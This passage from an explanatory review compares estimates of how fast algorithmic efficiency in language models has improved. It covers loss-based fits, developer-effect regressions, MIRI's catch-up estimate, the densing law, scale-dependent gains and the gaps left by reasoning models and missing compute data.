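Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known earlier estimate, using language-modelling loss instead of benchmarks. They fitted the effects of scale and date together for models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for this factor, using updated data.

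Their method assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Based on the formula, if the developers with the best recipes also train the largest models, the fit could attribute their advantage to compute, making β too high and the estimate of progress too low. If developers with weaker recipes compensate with extra compute, β could be too low and the estimate of progress too high.

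Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by including developer effects in their regression. They find that progress shared by all developers multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between their first release period (October 2022 to September 2023) and their last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of these periods are 19.5 months apart, so the gain was about 3.5× a year. Spread over the full 30 months, it would be 2.2× a year. On MATH Level 5, the gain was 11-fold, or 4.4× a year between midpoints.

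A steady yearly rate describes these data badly, however. The period effect is 0.70 in log-odds for the middle period and 0.69 for the last. All of the measured progress therefore came between the first period and the middle one, and none came afterwards. The estimate also changes with the sample:

| Sample | Effect of last period (log-odds) | Slope | Shared progress | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
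| All 809 models | 0.69 | 0.79 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.31 | 0.89 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| The 61 with less compute | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| The 61 with more compute | 0.80 | 0.47 | 51× | 11× |

Among the 122 models from major developers, the period effect is not statistically significant. Developer effects probably also capture some of the field's progress. For example, xAI released its models late in the sample, so the regression can hardly separate xAI's skill from what the whole field had learned by then. Only developers with models in several periods help distinguish the two.

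### Catching up with the best models

The same data show much faster progress if one tracks the model that reaches a fixed score with the least compute instead of the average model. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between January 2023 and the summer of 2024, or about 13× a year. When small developers are included, Mertens and colleagues find a fall of nearly 8,000-fold, which is about 36× a year even if spread over the whole sample period.

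*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this second approach. Aaron Scher wrote it for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He distinguishes catch-up progress, which reduces the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached, from frontier progress, in which better algorithms raise the highest capability that developers can reach.

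Followers can catch up faster because they know the goal is achievable and can train on text the first model wrote or distil that model directly. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer exceed them using the largest amount of compute already in use.

Scher measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold at every five points. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to log-compute over time. The median threshold gave progress of 16× a year. An average with his subjective weights gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

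The lines for individual thresholds range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, so they are very noisy. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less compute, according to the estimates, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter on the post suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and still got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average.

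He also compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model released about 7.5 months later. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning and further tuning, the two base models performed very close to each other. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months equals 40× a year, but one pair of models from a strong developer is weak evidence about the field. The newer model also cost more to run because it generated many more tokens per answer.

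| Estimate | Data | What it follows | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, language-modelling loss | The typical model | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, MMLU-Pro | The typical model after developer effects | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | Models with the highest capability | 6× (1–50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | Models with the best algorithms | 9× (3–40×) |
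| MIRI | 2023–2025, ten benchmarks combined | The cheapest model at each capability level | 16–60× |

These figures measure different things. The model that reaches a given level with the least training compute has often been distilled, been unusually lucky or had its compute underestimated, and each of these makes progress look faster. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks. The loss-based estimate covers only the main training run, so it misses improvements in later training. Falling prices, however, suggest a slower rate. Scher cites a study of open models by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), which estimated that algorithmic progress reduces the cost of running models by about 3× a year, and he treats it as modest evidence against his higher figures.

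His overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's guess is about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Both intervals include everything from 2× to 50×, so a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today could take 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²³ next year. This uncertainty matters for rules that apply above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on such rules, cites estimates of 3× to 60× and notes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as efficiency improves.

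### Has the upper edge of scores moved?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, after fine-tuning and other later training. This upper edge doesn't represent the typical model or the one trained with the least compute. The paper fits it for four release periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025.

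The edge held steady from one period to the next on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. It rose on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval. This suggests that developers got better at improving mathematics and instruction following with a given amount of compute, but made little progress on knowledge and general reasoning. Training on similar problems could explain part of the gain in mathematics.

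Comparing neighbouring quarters can easily miss slow progress. At 3.5× a year and with Mertens and colleagues' slope, a score of 50% would rise by less than three percentage points in three months. Over a full year it would rise by more than ten points, which would be harder to miss. But when the researchers evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, the old edges still held, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5.

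The stable edge on MMLU-Pro agrees with Mertens and colleagues' finding of no shared progress on that test after the middle period. Since both studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard, their agreement is only weak confirmation. A stable edge also does not rule out catch-up, because more developers may be getting close to it.

Progress looks very different when the number of parameters is held fixed instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the frontier rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the first and last dates in their data. But parameter count is a poor proxy for compute, because training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training it on 2 trillion.

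### Equivalent parameters and the densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures progress by model size, using a method that resembles reference-equivalent compute. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density on five benchmarks doubled about every 3.3 months, or 12× a year. According to the paper, this rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model.

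Density can rise quickly without any saving in training compute. On the Llama 2 line, Llama-3 8B's MMLU score corresponds to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, enough to train a 51-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Llama-3 8B therefore has a density of about 6.4 relative to Llama 2, even though its compute factor is only 0.84. Meta released the two families nine months apart, so this gain implies that density doubled every 3.4 months, almost exactly the published rate.

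The densing law is therefore mainly useful for predicting the size and running cost of a model with a given capability. Estimating the training cost also requires the token count.

The rate of progress also depends on the skill being measured. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and regressed accuracy on the logarithm of model size and release date. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It actually rose by about 1.6 points a year, a trend that could not be distinguished from zero. Better recipes seem to improve small models' reasoning far more than their factual recall.

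### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small LSTMs and Transformers, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTM was a leading design for language models before 2017, and nearly all the families discussed so far use the Transformer.

The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage keeps growing. By contrast, undoing several improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed how fast its loss falls with compute.

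Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of notable models in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training tokens reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total might be only 20-fold.

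If gains grow with scale, efficiency can appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. Under the formula for two families with different slopes, from the section on compute factors, if the newer family's slope is 35% steeper than the reference's and developers use 4.1 times as much compute each year as the year before, the compute factor grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6, every year with the same recipe.

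The choice of reference architecture can determine whether there is any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers.

A constant family factor would thus overstate the savings for small training runs and understate them for large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same criticism of the usual equation, capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Its deliberately extreme alternative is

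capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have more compute. The paper also offers a different explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up.

That paper treats the experiments as conclusive, but Epoch AI is rightly more cautious. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so applying the result to modern training runs requires extrapolating the curves by five or more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites supporting evidence from a literature review and small experiments by another team, which concluded that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

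The change from LSTMs to Transformers came before all the recent families, so it can't explain differences among them, and the later changes to Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not alter the slope. If gains among recent families do grow with scale, the cause is probably something the experiments left out, such as training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with changes in open datasets since 2019. On what they call a naive reading of their small-scale results, better data accounted for most of the progress.

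The evidence from families is mixed on whether algorithmic gains grow with scale. Qwen1.5's advantage over Llama 2 on MMLU shrinks with scale, but on MATH Level 5 the upper edge of scores moved mainly at high compute. Shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' data is also larger in the half with more compute, at 51× compared with 1.7×. But much of that difference comes from dividing by a flatter slope, and the two period effects have standard errors of 0.27 and 0.47, so the difference could easily be noise.

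### Reasoning models and missing compute figures

These estimates capture reasoning models poorly or not at all. Developers train such models with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on tests such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times as much pre-training compute. If so, one change in method brought a larger gain than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, in a sample that excludes reasoning models.

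Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting but generally counted only pre-training compute. He thinks later training added less than 10% for most of the models, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. He also left out the compute used to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning and 41 without it, so the same training run can look much more or less efficient depending on which score is used.

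Reasoning models may also have sped up progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. The change fell just short of the paper's criterion for an acceleration, and the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even so, a trend fitted mostly to earlier models could underestimate the current rate of progress.

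Better statistics cannot replace the missing compute figures. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast it is growing. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 because he had no good compute estimate for it, although it reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute. Including it would have made progress at that level look slower. The closed models of 2026 that lack compute estimates can't be included in these fits, however well they score.
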